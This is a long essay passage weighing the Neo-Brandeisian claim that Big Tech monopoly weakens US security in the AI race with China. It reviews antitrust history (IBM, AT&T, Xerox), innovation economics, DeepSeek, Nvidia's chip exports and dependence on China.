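# The Neo-Brandeisian argument that monopoly weakens US security in the AI race with China

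## The dispute over breaking up Big Tech while competing with China

Neo-Brandeisians are scholars, lawyers and activists who see concentrated private power as a political danger as well as an economic one. They take their name from Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who warned of a "curse of bigness". Since 2018 some of them have argued that monopoly in the US technology industry weakens the country in its rivalry with China, including in the race to build artificial intelligence.

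Neo-Brandeisians were responding to executives from Facebook and Google, who had been telling reporters that antitrust action against Big Tech (Alphabet, which owns Google, plus Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook, now Meta) would hand the lead to Chinese rivals. This claim is the China argument. Eight years later, Google has not been broken up. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, pointed out that two federal judges have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in online search and one in advertising technology, but neither ordered a breakup.

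### What antitrust law is for

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, for instance by fixing prices. It also forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, as opposed to making a better product, and it forbids mergers likely to lessen competition substantially. Being a monopoly is not in itself illegal. The New Republic's *The Threat Monopolies Pose to Democracy*, a sympathetic review of a book by the Columbia law professor Tim Wu, quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which called monopoly power and monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system".

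Since about 1980, the dominant antitrust test has been the consumer welfare standard, under which conduct or a merger is unlawful mainly when it harms consumers through price, output or quality. Robert Bork, the legal scholar who did most to establish the standard, argued that consumer welfare was the only goal of the antitrust laws. The standard also appealed to judges because they could measure prices.

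The Neo-Brandeisians think Bork got the history wrong. They argue that Congress also meant to disperse private power, and they often quote Senator John Sherman, who wrote the first antitrust act and called such power in one man's hands "a kingly prerogative, inconsistent with our form of government". Wu also has a more practical complaint. At a 2023 conference, whose transcript ProMarket published, he said that the consumer welfare standard tends to turn into "a price burden on the plaintiff in every single case", even where the real worry is innovation or the exclusion of rivals. This complaint matters more for national security than the dispute about Sherman, because slower invention or a fragile supplier may not show up in this year's prices, and some services, such as Facebook, charge users nothing.

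Wu wants courts to protect "the competitive process" instead, starting from presumptions about which conduct is illegal. He does not want judges to ask whether a given ruling helps democracy, a concern he said belongs "more in the preamble than it is in the test".

The label "Neo-Brandeisian" is partly Wu's own choice. His book's conclusion sets out "A Neo-Brandeisian Agenda", as a review on Mal Warwick on Books noted. Joshua Wright, a former Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission, prefers "hipster antitrust". Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, two law professors who agree with the Neo-Brandeisians on most questions here, call their approach "antimonopoly", a broader term that also covers utility-style regulation and publicly owned services.

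### *The Curse of Bigness*

That book, *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), is a short history. Wu argues that the United States and other countries gave up most of their checks on corporate concentration some forty years ago. He says this brought back the economics and politics of the first Gilded Age, with a few companies in each industry, great inequality, and angry voters whom far-right nationalists could recruit. Companies that grow rich enough can also capture the government that should restrain them. Wu therefore called antitrust "a kind of constitutional check on private power" in an interview with ProMarket about the book.

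Wu's boldest claim is that "the monopolist and the dictator tend to have overlapping interests". *Tim Wu's Bad History*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes this line and disputes it. Wu's main examples are Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. According to The New Republic, German monopolies and cartels in railroads, armaments and chemicals backed Hitler when few others did, then sustained his regime through the war.

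This is also where the book is weakest. Wu conceded to ProMarket that nobody fully understands what causes fascist uprisings, and described his view as "a strong instinct". National Review (2019) objected more sharply that Germany between the wars had hardly any antitrust law, and that a law based on consumer welfare would also have stopped its monopolies. If that is right, the German case supports having an antitrust law but offers little support for a Neo-Brandeisian one.

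The security argument does not depend on Wu's account of Hitler's industrialists, because monopoly could leave the United States weaker against China even if that account is wrong.

### The executives' case

In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the Senate about how a political consultancy had harvested the data of 87 million users. A photographer captured his notes, and Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* reported that the entry under "Break up FB?" read "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies". He made the argument publicly in July, when asked about calls to break up Facebook. Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018) quoted him as saying that the alternative to American companies exporting across the world was "frankly, going to be the Chinese companies", which in his view did not share American values.

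Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, argued against a breakup on CNBC in May 2019. She said it would not address the "underlying issues" that people cared about (AFP, 2019) and that Beijing was not going to break up its own companies (Tech Brew, 2019). Days later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told The Daily Telegraph that there was no legal basis for breakups and that Western "regulatory bias" gave China an advantage (reproduced in Boing Boing's *Big Tech*, 2019).

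Opponents of breaking up Big Tech argue that the United States needs its giants to win an arms race in AI, and that Chinese giants will take over the world's markets if American ones shrink. Both arguments treat Big Tech as a set of national champions, meaning large domestic companies that a government protects or favors so that they can compete abroad. The idea also had support in Europe, where the French and German finance ministers were asking for European "industrial champions" at about the same time, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Why Monopolies Abroad Don't Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019). Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the companies, shared their executives' concern. He told Axios he feared that "we kneecapped American companies and they were simply replaced by Chinese tech companies".

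Zuckerberg had spent years courting Beijing in the hope of getting Facebook into China, which invites cynicism about his argument. A self-serving argument can still be correct, so the factual replies are more useful. Jim Lewis, a former State Department official, told Axios that Chinese companies face "significant obstacles" in a global market, and Axios pointed to foreign customers' doubts that these companies would keep data from their government. Later events also partly undercut Sandberg's point about Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Fear of Chinese Competition Won't Preserve U.S. Tech Leadership* (2022) noted that by April 2022 Chinese regulators had imposed record antitrust fines and strict privacy rules on their own technology companies. These measures fell short of breakups, though, and one of Beijing's motives was to consolidate power.

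The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank, called the choice between breaking up Big Tech and competing with China a false one, arguing that if Facebook had to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, both would still exist and still be American. This seems roughly right for social networks, but the argument is less convincing where a company's advantage comes from its size.

### Bateman's harder version

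Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, began his Wall Street Journal article *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (2019) with cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power from someone else's data centers. The Pentagon was planning a worldwide cloud, JEDI, that had to keep working on battlefields and under attack. It found two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, with a combined market value of $1.9 trillion. Bateman inferred that only companies with vast resources could have paid for the global network of hardened data centers and undersea cables the job required.

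His second example was intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) compels US companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents. Popular services attract users from around the world, including hostile ones. If smaller American companies lost those users to Alibaba or Baidu, which can ignore FISA, the US would lose access to their data. Even if a small site kept its users, it would have data on only part of a suspect's online activity, while a giant has data on the same person from many services.

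The cloud example is weaker than it appears, because Amazon's market value includes its online store, and splitting the store from the cloud business would leave the data centers intact. The FISA example is harder to answer, because the surveillance advantage comes from the companies' sprawl itself. Someone who opposes that much surveillance on grounds of liberty still concedes Bateman's point about security.

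Bateman also criticized the companies. Facebook and YouTube had built algorithms that terrorists and foreign governments could exploit, Google had opened a research center in China, and Apple had censored Chinese apps. Like Wu, he blamed "unaccountable power" for the platforms' negligence. But he wanted someone to assess how a breakup would harm security before one was ordered. His recommendations were modest: tailor any remedy for illegal conduct to protect national security, keep federal authorities rather than the states in charge of the cases, and have Congress hear from security experts.

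### The replies from Wu and Sitaraman

Wu had answered Zuckerberg ten months earlier in *Don't Fall for Facebook's 'China Argument'*, published in The New York Times on December 10, 2018. He called the argument Big Tech's version of "too big to fail". He acknowledged that the Chinese technology sector was growing, that the state backed many of its companies, and that by one count eight of the world's 20 largest technology firms were Chinese. But he rejected the conclusion that Washington should therefore protect American technology companies.

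Wu reasoned that today's leading companies rarely stay ahead. A government that lets its champions dominate their markets and buy up competitors also protects them from whatever would have replaced them, and Wu considered letting the new replace the old America's "signature advantage". "Fierce competition at home yields stronger industries overall", he wrote. His evidence was one historical comparison, between a Japan that sheltered its technology giants and a United States that took IBM to court and broke up AT&T. He concluded that if America stopped letting the new replace the old, the future of technology might belong to China.

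This is an argument about industrial strength. Wu did not discuss military contracts, intelligence, or AI in the op-ed, so the argument does not address Bateman's examples.

Sitaraman (2020) went further in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, published that January, calling the security case against breakups "backwards". He argued that many of the large companies rely on China or want to expand there, which gives Beijing influence over them. He also argued that concentration slows innovation and weakens the defense industry by leaving the government with few contractors. His remedies included undoing past mergers, keeping platform owners out of the businesses that operate on their platforms, imposing a duty to treat customers equally, and funding research with public money. He cited Bateman's article and answered its point about contractors, saying that if only a few companies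 can do defense work, the goal should be to have more of them. He did not address the point about FISA.

### Wu on AI and China since then

Wu joined the Biden White House in 2021 as an adviser on technology and competition policy, and helped write that year's executive order on competition. Congress did not pass the technology antitrust bills that he and the president wanted. His next book, *The Age of Extraction* (2025), describes how platforms that once helped other businesses came to profit at their expense. He proposes breakups, limits on which lines of business a platform may enter, and utility-style regulation.

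Eby (2026), in *Is Antitrust Enough?*, a review of that book for The Nation, repeated Bateman's objection from the left. Eby has no affection for the platforms and would like public ownership of digital infrastructure, but argued that Washington benefits from concentration. A few FISA orders reach billions of users, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, a handful of companies restricted Russian state media faster than fragmented networks could have. Wu assumes that American entrepreneurs will fill the space the giants leave. Eby, who has no financial stake in the companies, raised the same question as Zuckerberg: "why would that vacuum remain American?"

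Wu wrote about China again in a December 2025 Financial Times essay, *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025), which a Manhattan community paper reprinted in January as *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?* (2026). By his figures, big American technology companies had spent more than $350 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, compared with roughly $100 billion in China, but China had put an estimated $940 billion into clean energy, grids and batteries in 2024. He thought the United States was staking everything on AI while China spread its investments. He partly blamed the concentration of the American industry, since a few companies making all the spending decisions are prone to groupthink. He also described the "AI race" itself as "an excellent messaging and lobbying tool" against antitrust enforcement.

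Wu's essay has two weaknesses. He suggested that AI progress might become more incremental over the next decade, but 2026 showed no sign of this, although one year cannot settle the question. He also observed that American venture capital was "as fixated on AI as the tech platforms themselves". Venture capital is made up of many firms, so if they all made the same bet, concentration may not have caused it.

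The essay also marks a change in Wu's position. In 2018 he accepted that the US was in a contest with China and disputed how to win it; by 2025 he doubted that China was running the same race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and deny that there is a race worth running. That would defeat the China argument, but it would also make the Neo-Brandeisian reply to it much less urgent. The companies' defenders have also changed their argument. Truth on the Market's *The Missing Rival* criticizes regulators who fear an AI oligopoly for leaving Chinese developers out of their market definitions. On that view, competition from China is a reason to doubt that the monopoly exists, even before considering the harm of breaking it up.

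### What the argument has to prove

"Monopoly weakens American security" bundles together several causal claims, and each could fail without the others.

The Neo-Brandeisian argument depends partly on the claim that monopoly slows innovation. For the argument to hold, American companies would have to be inventing less in technologies that matter for competition with China than they would if they had more rivals.

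Another argument is that monopoly makes companies depend on China, or makes the government depend on a few suppliers. This argument holds only if the companies' size causes the dependence. A small company that makes all its products in China also depends on China, and breaking up a larger one would not obviously make the resulting companies less dependent.

Bateman and Eby attack the further claim that the remedies would add more security than they take away. This claim could be false even if the rest of the argument is true, since a breakup might free a generation of inventors and still deprive intelligence agencies of a valuable source. Whether it holds also depends on the remedy. Separating Instagram from Facebook would not affect any military data centers, while separating a cloud company from the AI developer it funds might determine who can afford to build the next model.

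## The claim that monopoly slows American innovation

Economists have argued for more than sixty years about whether a company without serious rivals invents less than it could.

### Why a secure monopolist may not bother

Kenneth Arrow gave the standard reason why a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A monopolist already earns profits from its old product, and a new product would partly replace them. Economists call this the replacement effect.

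Suppose a monopolist earns 100 and could earn 130 with a better product that costs 50 to develop. It would gain only 30 by spending 50, so it doesn't invest. An outsider has no existing profits to lose. If the outsider could win the whole market with the better product, it would gain 130 for the same 50, so it would invest.

The monopolist declines to invest only because it feels secure. Once it expects the outsider to displace it, it would earn nothing by declining and 80 by investing (130 minus 50 in costs), so it invests too. The threat of entry therefore matters more than the number of companies in the market. But the monopolist could instead stop the outsider, perhaps by buying it before it develops the product or by cutting off its access to customers. If that costs less than 20, the monopolist keeps more than the 80 it would earn by investing, and the better product never appears.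 Antitrust law is supposed to make this option expensive or unavailable.

The arithmetic depends on some assumptions. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, notes that Arrow's result concerns a secure monopolist improving a production process. The ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product that sells alongside the old one, since a company that owns both can stop them from undercutting each other. The inventor must also be able to keep the reward. If imitators left the outsider with only 40 of its 130, it would not invest either. Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist might keep more of the gains from an invention, but said this had to be weighed against the weaker incentive to innovate that comes from its existing profits (quoted in Shapiro, *Competition and Innovation*, 2012).

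Joseph Schumpeter, writing twenty years before Arrow, thought large companies had the advantage in innovation. Research is costly and often fails, and in his view only large, secure profits can pay for it. Katz and Shelanski's *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets* describes a modern school that, for this reason, wants antitrust enforcers to worry less about short-term competition. Schumpeter also described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new companies displace old ones, and Wu can cite that idea to support his own argument.

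Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, thought the dispute gave enforcers no reason to hesitate. He cited the economist Massimo Motta's conclusion that an intermediate amount of competition may be best for innovation, but that monopoly is worse than competitive market structures. How this applies to Big Tech is still debatable, because these companies dominate different markets but compete hard with each other in AI.

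### IBM and the Japanese champions

Wu's 2018 comparison, which Sitaraman repeated, starts with Japan's government backing NEC, Panasonic and Toshiba while the US government sued IBM. The Justice Department filed the suit in 1969 and asked for a breakup. It estimated that IBM then took about 70% of annual revenue in general-purpose computers. The trial ran from 1975 to 1981. The Reagan administration dropped the case in 1982 without any remedy, so no suit was pending for most of the 1980s. The case could therefore have changed the industry only by making IBM's managers more cautious.

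In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, Wu argues that fear of antitrust enforcement mattered a great deal. His best example is IBM, which had supplied software only as part of a package with its machines. In 1969, IBM began selling software separately, hoping to head off the antitrust lawsuit against it. Wu reports in a later working paper, *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, that IBM's general counsel had called the bundling a glaring violation of antitrust law. This is good evidence that the legal threat led to the change, because it shows what IBM was thinking at the time. An independent software industry grew up over the following decade.

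It is less clear that antitrust opened up the personal computer market. IBM bought its operating system from Microsoft and its processor from Intel without demanding exclusive contracts, which let Compaq and others build compatible machines. Wu attributes this to IBM's caution about antitrust, but admits that the company may simply have been "too stupid" to see what the machine was worth. The Mercatus Center's *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, which summarizes the work of the economic historian Richard Langlois, lists as false the claim that lawsuits stopped IBM from monopolizing the PC.

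Japan is a poor control group because it differed from the United States in its universities, military research and venture capital, as well as in how it treated monopolies. Wu also cites Britain, which, like Japan, protected a national computer champion and failed to develop a strong software industry. He concedes that nobody can determine how necessary antitrust was to America's success.

His working paper also compares four American industries. The government fought monopolies in computing and telecommunications but mostly left carmakers and aircraft makers alone. By Wu's figures, computing and software grew by roughly 20 to 35% a year between 1960 and 2007, and telecommunications grew by 6 to 8%. Cars grew by 2.4% and aerospace by 1.2%. Government lawyers drafted a complaint seeking to break up General Motors but never filed it. American carmakers' share of the US market fell from 94%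 in 1961 to less than half by 2008.

An alternative explanation is that chips kept improving for decades in a way that jet airliners could not. Wu calls this "technological destiny" and thinks both it and antitrust played a part. Four industries are too few to determine how much of the difference each explains.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose corporate donors have included Google and Microsoft, argues in *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* that the lawsuit made IBM's leaders timid and that the company is now much diminished. This is compatible with most of what Wu says, because ITIF is judging by what happened to IBM, while Wu is judging by what happened to American computing. Wu's measure is better for a contest between countries, provided that the companies that replace the old champion are also American, as they mostly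 were in computing.

### AT&T and the answering machine

The data on AT&T are better. Its Bell System controlled more than 85% of local telephone service and, through its subsidiary Western Electric, 82% of the equipment market. Rival equipment makers and long-distance carriers needed Bell's local lines to reach customers, and complained that Bell refused to connect them. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies.

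Bell's laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934. Managers kept it from the public because they feared that people would make fewer calls, according to Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*. Sitaraman also uses this case, which is a clear example of the replacement effect. But the same laboratories invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, so this example cannot show that Bell held back innovation overall.

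Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting by US-based inventors in technologies where Bell was active with patenting in similar technologies where it was not. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's fields rose 19% relative to the others (95% confidence interval: 7 to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, but its output of top inventions did not fall. Research spending in the industry also jumped, which makes it less likely that companies were just filing more patents without inventing more.

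The breakup seems to have worked by letting rivals in. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58% in 1986. An earlier antitrust settlement supports this explanation. In 1956 Bell agreed to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, Bell could still shut competitors out.

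This is probably the strongest evidence the Neo-Brandeisians have. But it measures patents, which are a weak indicator of commercial or military value, and it relies on the assumption that the two groups of technologies would otherwise have followed similar trends. Whether Washington needed to break up AT&T is also disputed. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, Crandall (2001) considered it the one breakup that had clearly increased competition, but thought a simple regulatory rule would have achieved the same result. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the Federal Communications Commission had tried such rules for more than 60 years.

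ITIF objects that Bell Labs declined and foreign companies came to dominate the global market for telecom equipment. The patent study does not answer this objection, because it covers the years up to 1990 and has no data on who made the equipment later. But ITIF shows only that the decline came after the breakup, and gives no comparison that would show the breakup caused it.

### Xerox, where the foreigners won

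Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, prefers the example of Xerox. The company had about 95% of the US market for plain-paper copiers in 1972, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of monopolization. Xerox agreed in 1975 to license its patents to competitors. According to ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), its market share fell below 14% within four years, and Japanese companies such as Canon and Sharp took most of the share it lost.

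Some of ITIF's details are doubtful. It writes that Xerox had to license most of its portfolio for free. The economist Robin Mamrak, citing the FTC's order, instead describes three free licenses per company, followed by royalties of up to 1.5% of revenue. The title of a trade magazine's history, RTM World's *How Xerox Lost Half its Market Share*, also gives a much smaller loss than ITIF does. But ITIF is right about the main point, that the Japanese benefited.

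In *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, Mamrak (2023) compared technologies that the licensing order affected more with ones it affected less. Companies other than Xerox filed about 160 more US patent applications a year, an increase of around 1.4%. Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer. Almost all of the increase came from established Japanese companies, and Mamrak found no clear effect on American companies.

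In ProMarket, he attributes this to the kinds of copiers the entrants built, not to their nationality. American entrants such as IBM and Kodak built big machines, which made up most of Xerox's sales, while the Japanese built small, cheap copiers for customers Xerox had ignored. David Kearns, who later ran Xerox, admitted that it had "lost touch with its customers". The company had judged each new machine against its own older models. The Neo-Brandeisians can therefore fairly cite Xerox as a monopolist that stopped paying attention. American customers got cheaper and better copiers after the government intervened, but the Neo-Brandeisians cannot claim that American inventors gained.

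The Xerox order is a warning about remedies that give foreign competitors access to a company's technology, which a breakup would not do by itself. Wu lists "free riding by foreign competitors" among the ways antitrust can fail as industrial policy. The Xerox order helped competitors in Japan, a US ally, but an order that opened an American AI company's technology to everyone in 2026 could help Chinese developers. The Xerox case suggests that established foreign rivals might be better placed than American startups to use that technology.

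### Who would pay for the research

In his 2020 essay, Sitaraman responded to Schumpeter's point about money. He acknowledged the worry that AI, robotics and quantum computing might cost more than smaller competitors could afford. His first answer was that the largest tech companies would still be rich after a breakup, as Facebook would have billions of users even without Instagram and WhatsApp.

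His second proposal was that the government should pay for more research itself. Public money could support basic science with no obvious product, or work that threatened the incumbents' businesses. It would also be less likely to go into improving surveillance and personalized advertising.

AI developers also need data, and in 2020 many people thought this was the tech giants' main advantage. Sitaraman suggested a public data commons, in which approved businesses, local governments and nonprofits would train their systems on government data and contribute new, anonymized data. Alternatively, the government could let companies keep a monopoly over data only if they gave others access in a usable format. Sitaraman did not explain how such a rule would keep Chinese companies out, which is a concern given the Xerox case.

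In *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security*, ITIF responds that the five largest US technology companies spend more than $150 billion a year on research and development, more than any country except the United States and China. In 2021, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together outspent the top 81 Chinese-owned companies. ITIF also doubts that the government can afford to step in, given the size of the national debt.

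These figures measure spending, and some of that money goes into phones, shopping and advertising. They also come from five companies that ITIF itself says compete intensely with each other. If this competition drives the spending, it is a reason to preserve competition. ITIF makes a better argument when it grants that many small companies might produce more patents in total, but says they could not put enough money into a single project. The AT&T study cannot settle this, because patent counts do not show whether anyone could have afforded one enormous project.

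AI has made such projects more common. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025) lists spending plans for that year: $100 billion in capital spending at Amazon, $75 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure at Google, and $60 billion at Meta. Public funding could pay for research these companies neglect, but sums this large would be hard to replace, so a breakup's effect on innovation depends heavily on whether the spending would continue.

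### DeepSeek and the price of catching up

The argument about money looked weaker in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released a model that seemed to match the best American ones. NITI Aayog (2025), an Indian government think tank, reported the company's claim that it had trained an earlier model, V3, for $5.6 million on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that DeepSeek had caught the American giants unprepared with "a fraction of the resources", and took this as a reason for more competition in the United States. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) also argued that startups, rather than national champions, drive AI innovation.

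DeepSeek's cost figure covered only the final training run, not staff, earlier experiments or chip purchases. The Cipher Brief's *China's Tech Sector Shouldn't Grow at Expense of U.S. Companies* reported a widespread suspicion that DeepSeek had relied on stockpiled American hardware. Copying a result is also cheaper than achieving it first. Unlike Sitaraman, ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025) treated DeepSeek's success as proof that China was catching up, and so as a reason to stop attacking American companies.

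DeepSeek is only one Chinese startup, so its success doesn't establish either reading. It did show that a newcomer could build a strong model without a giant company's budget. This is a problem for ITIF's argument and also for Sitaraman's, because if newcomers can enter this easily, monopoly does little to block them, at least in building models.

NITI Aayog credited DeepSeek's result to the design and efficiency of its models. This seems to favor Arrow, since a company with good ideas can make up for a smaller budget. But researchers also need computing power to find out which ideas work, and the $5.6 million did not include those experiments. Schumpeter's point about money therefore still holds, even if a smaller company can afford any single training run.

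ITIF puts the computing cost of developing a model like GPT-4 at far more than $100 million. It also cites a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centers and energy. But none of those three belongs to Big Tech, so investment on this scale does not have to come from the companies that Neo-Brandeisians want to break up.

### The newcomers and their patrons

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important test of this claim because both are much newer than the tech giants and compete with them directly. Sitaraman named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the leading developers of AI models.

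The early history fits Arrow's story well. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but it was OpenAI that released ChatGPT five years later. Brookings says Google delayed breakthroughs to protect its existing business. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce searches. Caution may also explain part of the delay, because early chatbots made embarrassing mistakes. Once ChatGPT became a threat, Google invested heavily, as the monopolist in the example does when it expects to be displaced.

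But established companies funded the newcomers. Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Amazon and Google did the same for Anthropic. Profits from established businesses paid for risky research, much as Schumpeter would have predicted. Sitaraman himself calls the newer companies "well-resourced juggernauts". In its last days, the Biden administration warned that partnerships like Microsoft's with OpenAI might become anticompetitive. ITIF saw the same investments as proof of a thriving industry.

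Microsoft's motives suggest a way to reconcile the two theories. Its large, secure profits from software let it fund OpenAI, and its small share of the search market meant it had little to lose if chatbots replaced search. Google had the money and the research but much more to lose. In this case, innovation benefited from having several rich companies with different businesses to protect. That is an argument against letting them merge or divide up the market, but it does not show that breaking them up would have produced ChatGPT sooner.

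## The claim that monopoly makes the United States dependent

Large technology companies could leave the United States exposed even if they invented as much as smaller ones. Sitaraman argued in 2020 that the Pentagon comes to rely on large companies that have themselves come to rely on China. He and Tejas Narechania later added that almost every AI product relies on the same few suppliers of chips and computing power.

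### China's market

Sitaraman calls a company's reliance on China "entanglement." China has 1.4 billion consumers, and its government decides which foreign companies may sell to them. A company that wants to enter or stay in the Chinese market therefore has reason to please Beijing.

A company with business in China may share technology with Chinese partners, which must pass it on to the army under a doctrine called civil-military fusion. It may also censor itself, both inside and outside China. Mercedes-Benz deleted an Instagram post quoting the Dalai Lama, removing it for customers everywhere, after the People's Daily attacked the company. The company may also lobby Washington for policies that suit its Chinese business, perhaps because it sincerely believes they are good economics.

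In 2020, Sitaraman gave examples of American technology companies that worked with China or tried to. Google had announced an AI center in Beijing and had proposed Project Dragonfly, a search engine that would have obeyed Chinese censors. Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to China. Microsoft had built an edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government. Facebook had stayed out of China only because Beijing kept blocking it.

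Two years later, Ellis and Frederick (2022) made the same argument from the right in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. They denied that companies so entangled with the Chinese Communist Party could be national champions. They focused on Apple, which then assembled nearly all its iPhones, iPads and Macs in China and made almost a fifth of its sales there. A Chinese state-owned company held the iCloud data and could legally cooperate with the security services.

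Ellis and Frederick also noted that Apple blocked privacy tools and the encrypted messaging app Signal from its Chinese app store. iPhone users in China had no other store, so Beijing had to pressure only one company. This example ties monopoly to Chinese influence more closely than most of Sitaraman's do, although Beijing could presumably order a rival store to remove the same apps.

Some of these ties have since loosened. Google dropped Dragonfly after a public backlash. In May 2025, as Washington was raising tariffs on Chinese goods, Apple's chief executive Tim Cook said that most iPhones sold in the United States that quarter would come from India. But in July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Americans who supervised them often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft said within days that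 it had stopped the practice.

### Nvidia's chip sales

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, is the best recent test of Sitaraman's argument. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of AI chips to China. Three months later it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip made to fit within US export limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year it approved sales of the more powerful H200.

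Officials licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records marked the chips as approved but not shipped. Three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that issues the licenses, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

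In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in a single quarter. By November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

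Nvidia lobbied much as Sitaraman would have predicted. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million so that the company could keep selling chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

Other details of the story fit his argument less well. The licensed Hopper sales made up only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Beijing can't gain much leverage over Nvidia by threatening sales that small. The company seems to have been lobbying for the much larger sales it hoped to make.

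Teter also campaigned through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents many chip companies. Sitaraman expects companies in a competitive market to have different interests and so lobby against each other, as James Madison expected of political factions. But chip companies share an interest in selling to China, and AMD, Nvidia's much smaller rival, was among those that won licenses.

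### Would smaller companies stay out?

Sitaraman's case for breakups depends on his prediction that in a market with many companies, some would find suppliers outside China, build at home or ignore China altogether, because of cost, strategy or personal conviction.

Suppose a large company makes 20% of its sales in China, and the government splits it into ten equal companies. Five of them leave China, and the other five take over their Chinese sales. The industry still makes 20% of its sales there. Beijing now has no hold over half of the companies, but the others make a third of their sales in China and are more vulnerable than the original company was. The breakup helps if the United States can get what it needs from the five that left, but not if one of the other five makes something essential.

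Sitaraman concedes that the opposite of his hypothesis is possible in theory. A company with monopoly profits can afford to turn China down, while small companies with thin margins may need every customer they can find. He rejects this because the technology market is already concentrated and the largest companies are still "desperate to integrate further". But evidence from a concentrated market can't show whether smaller companies would be less eager to do business in China.

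A better test would compare large and small companies in the same business. AMD is evidence against Sitaraman's argument. Ellis and Frederick consider the other giants less dependent on China than Apple, probably because Apple makes more physical goods. This suggests that a company's products affect its dependence on China at least as much as its size does.

Ellis and Frederick compare the giants with startups such as Anduril and Shield AI, which build autonomous weapons and aircraft and say they are committed to American security. These startups sell mainly to the US military and its allies, so they never had Chinese sales to give up.

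### Whether export controls would do the job

Export controls deal with the sale of technology more directly than a breakup would. A ban on selling a chip to China applies to both Nvidia and AMD, and would apply to every part of a divided Nvidia. A complete ban also spares officials from working out which Chinese buyers have ties to the army. Sitaraman thinks narrower rules fail here because many of those ties are informal.

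Whether to ban the sales is still in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions could help Huawei, a Chinese maker of AI chips, build a protected market. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both positions appear in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use them.

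Export controls don't address Apple's factories or self-censorship. They also depend on a government that can resist the companies it regulates. Washington went from halting exports to hurriedly approving them in about a year, while the industry lobbied for access. The best reason to think size matters here is that a richer company can buy more influence over the rules. But $10.5 million in lobbying is a small sum even for companies far smaller than Nvidia, so a breakup might not reduce the lobbying much.

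### The Pentagon's suppliers

Sitaraman expects the United States to become dependent on the tech giants, as it is on the big weapons makers. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 67% of 183 major weapons contracts had no competition. Almost half of the contracts went to a handful of companies.

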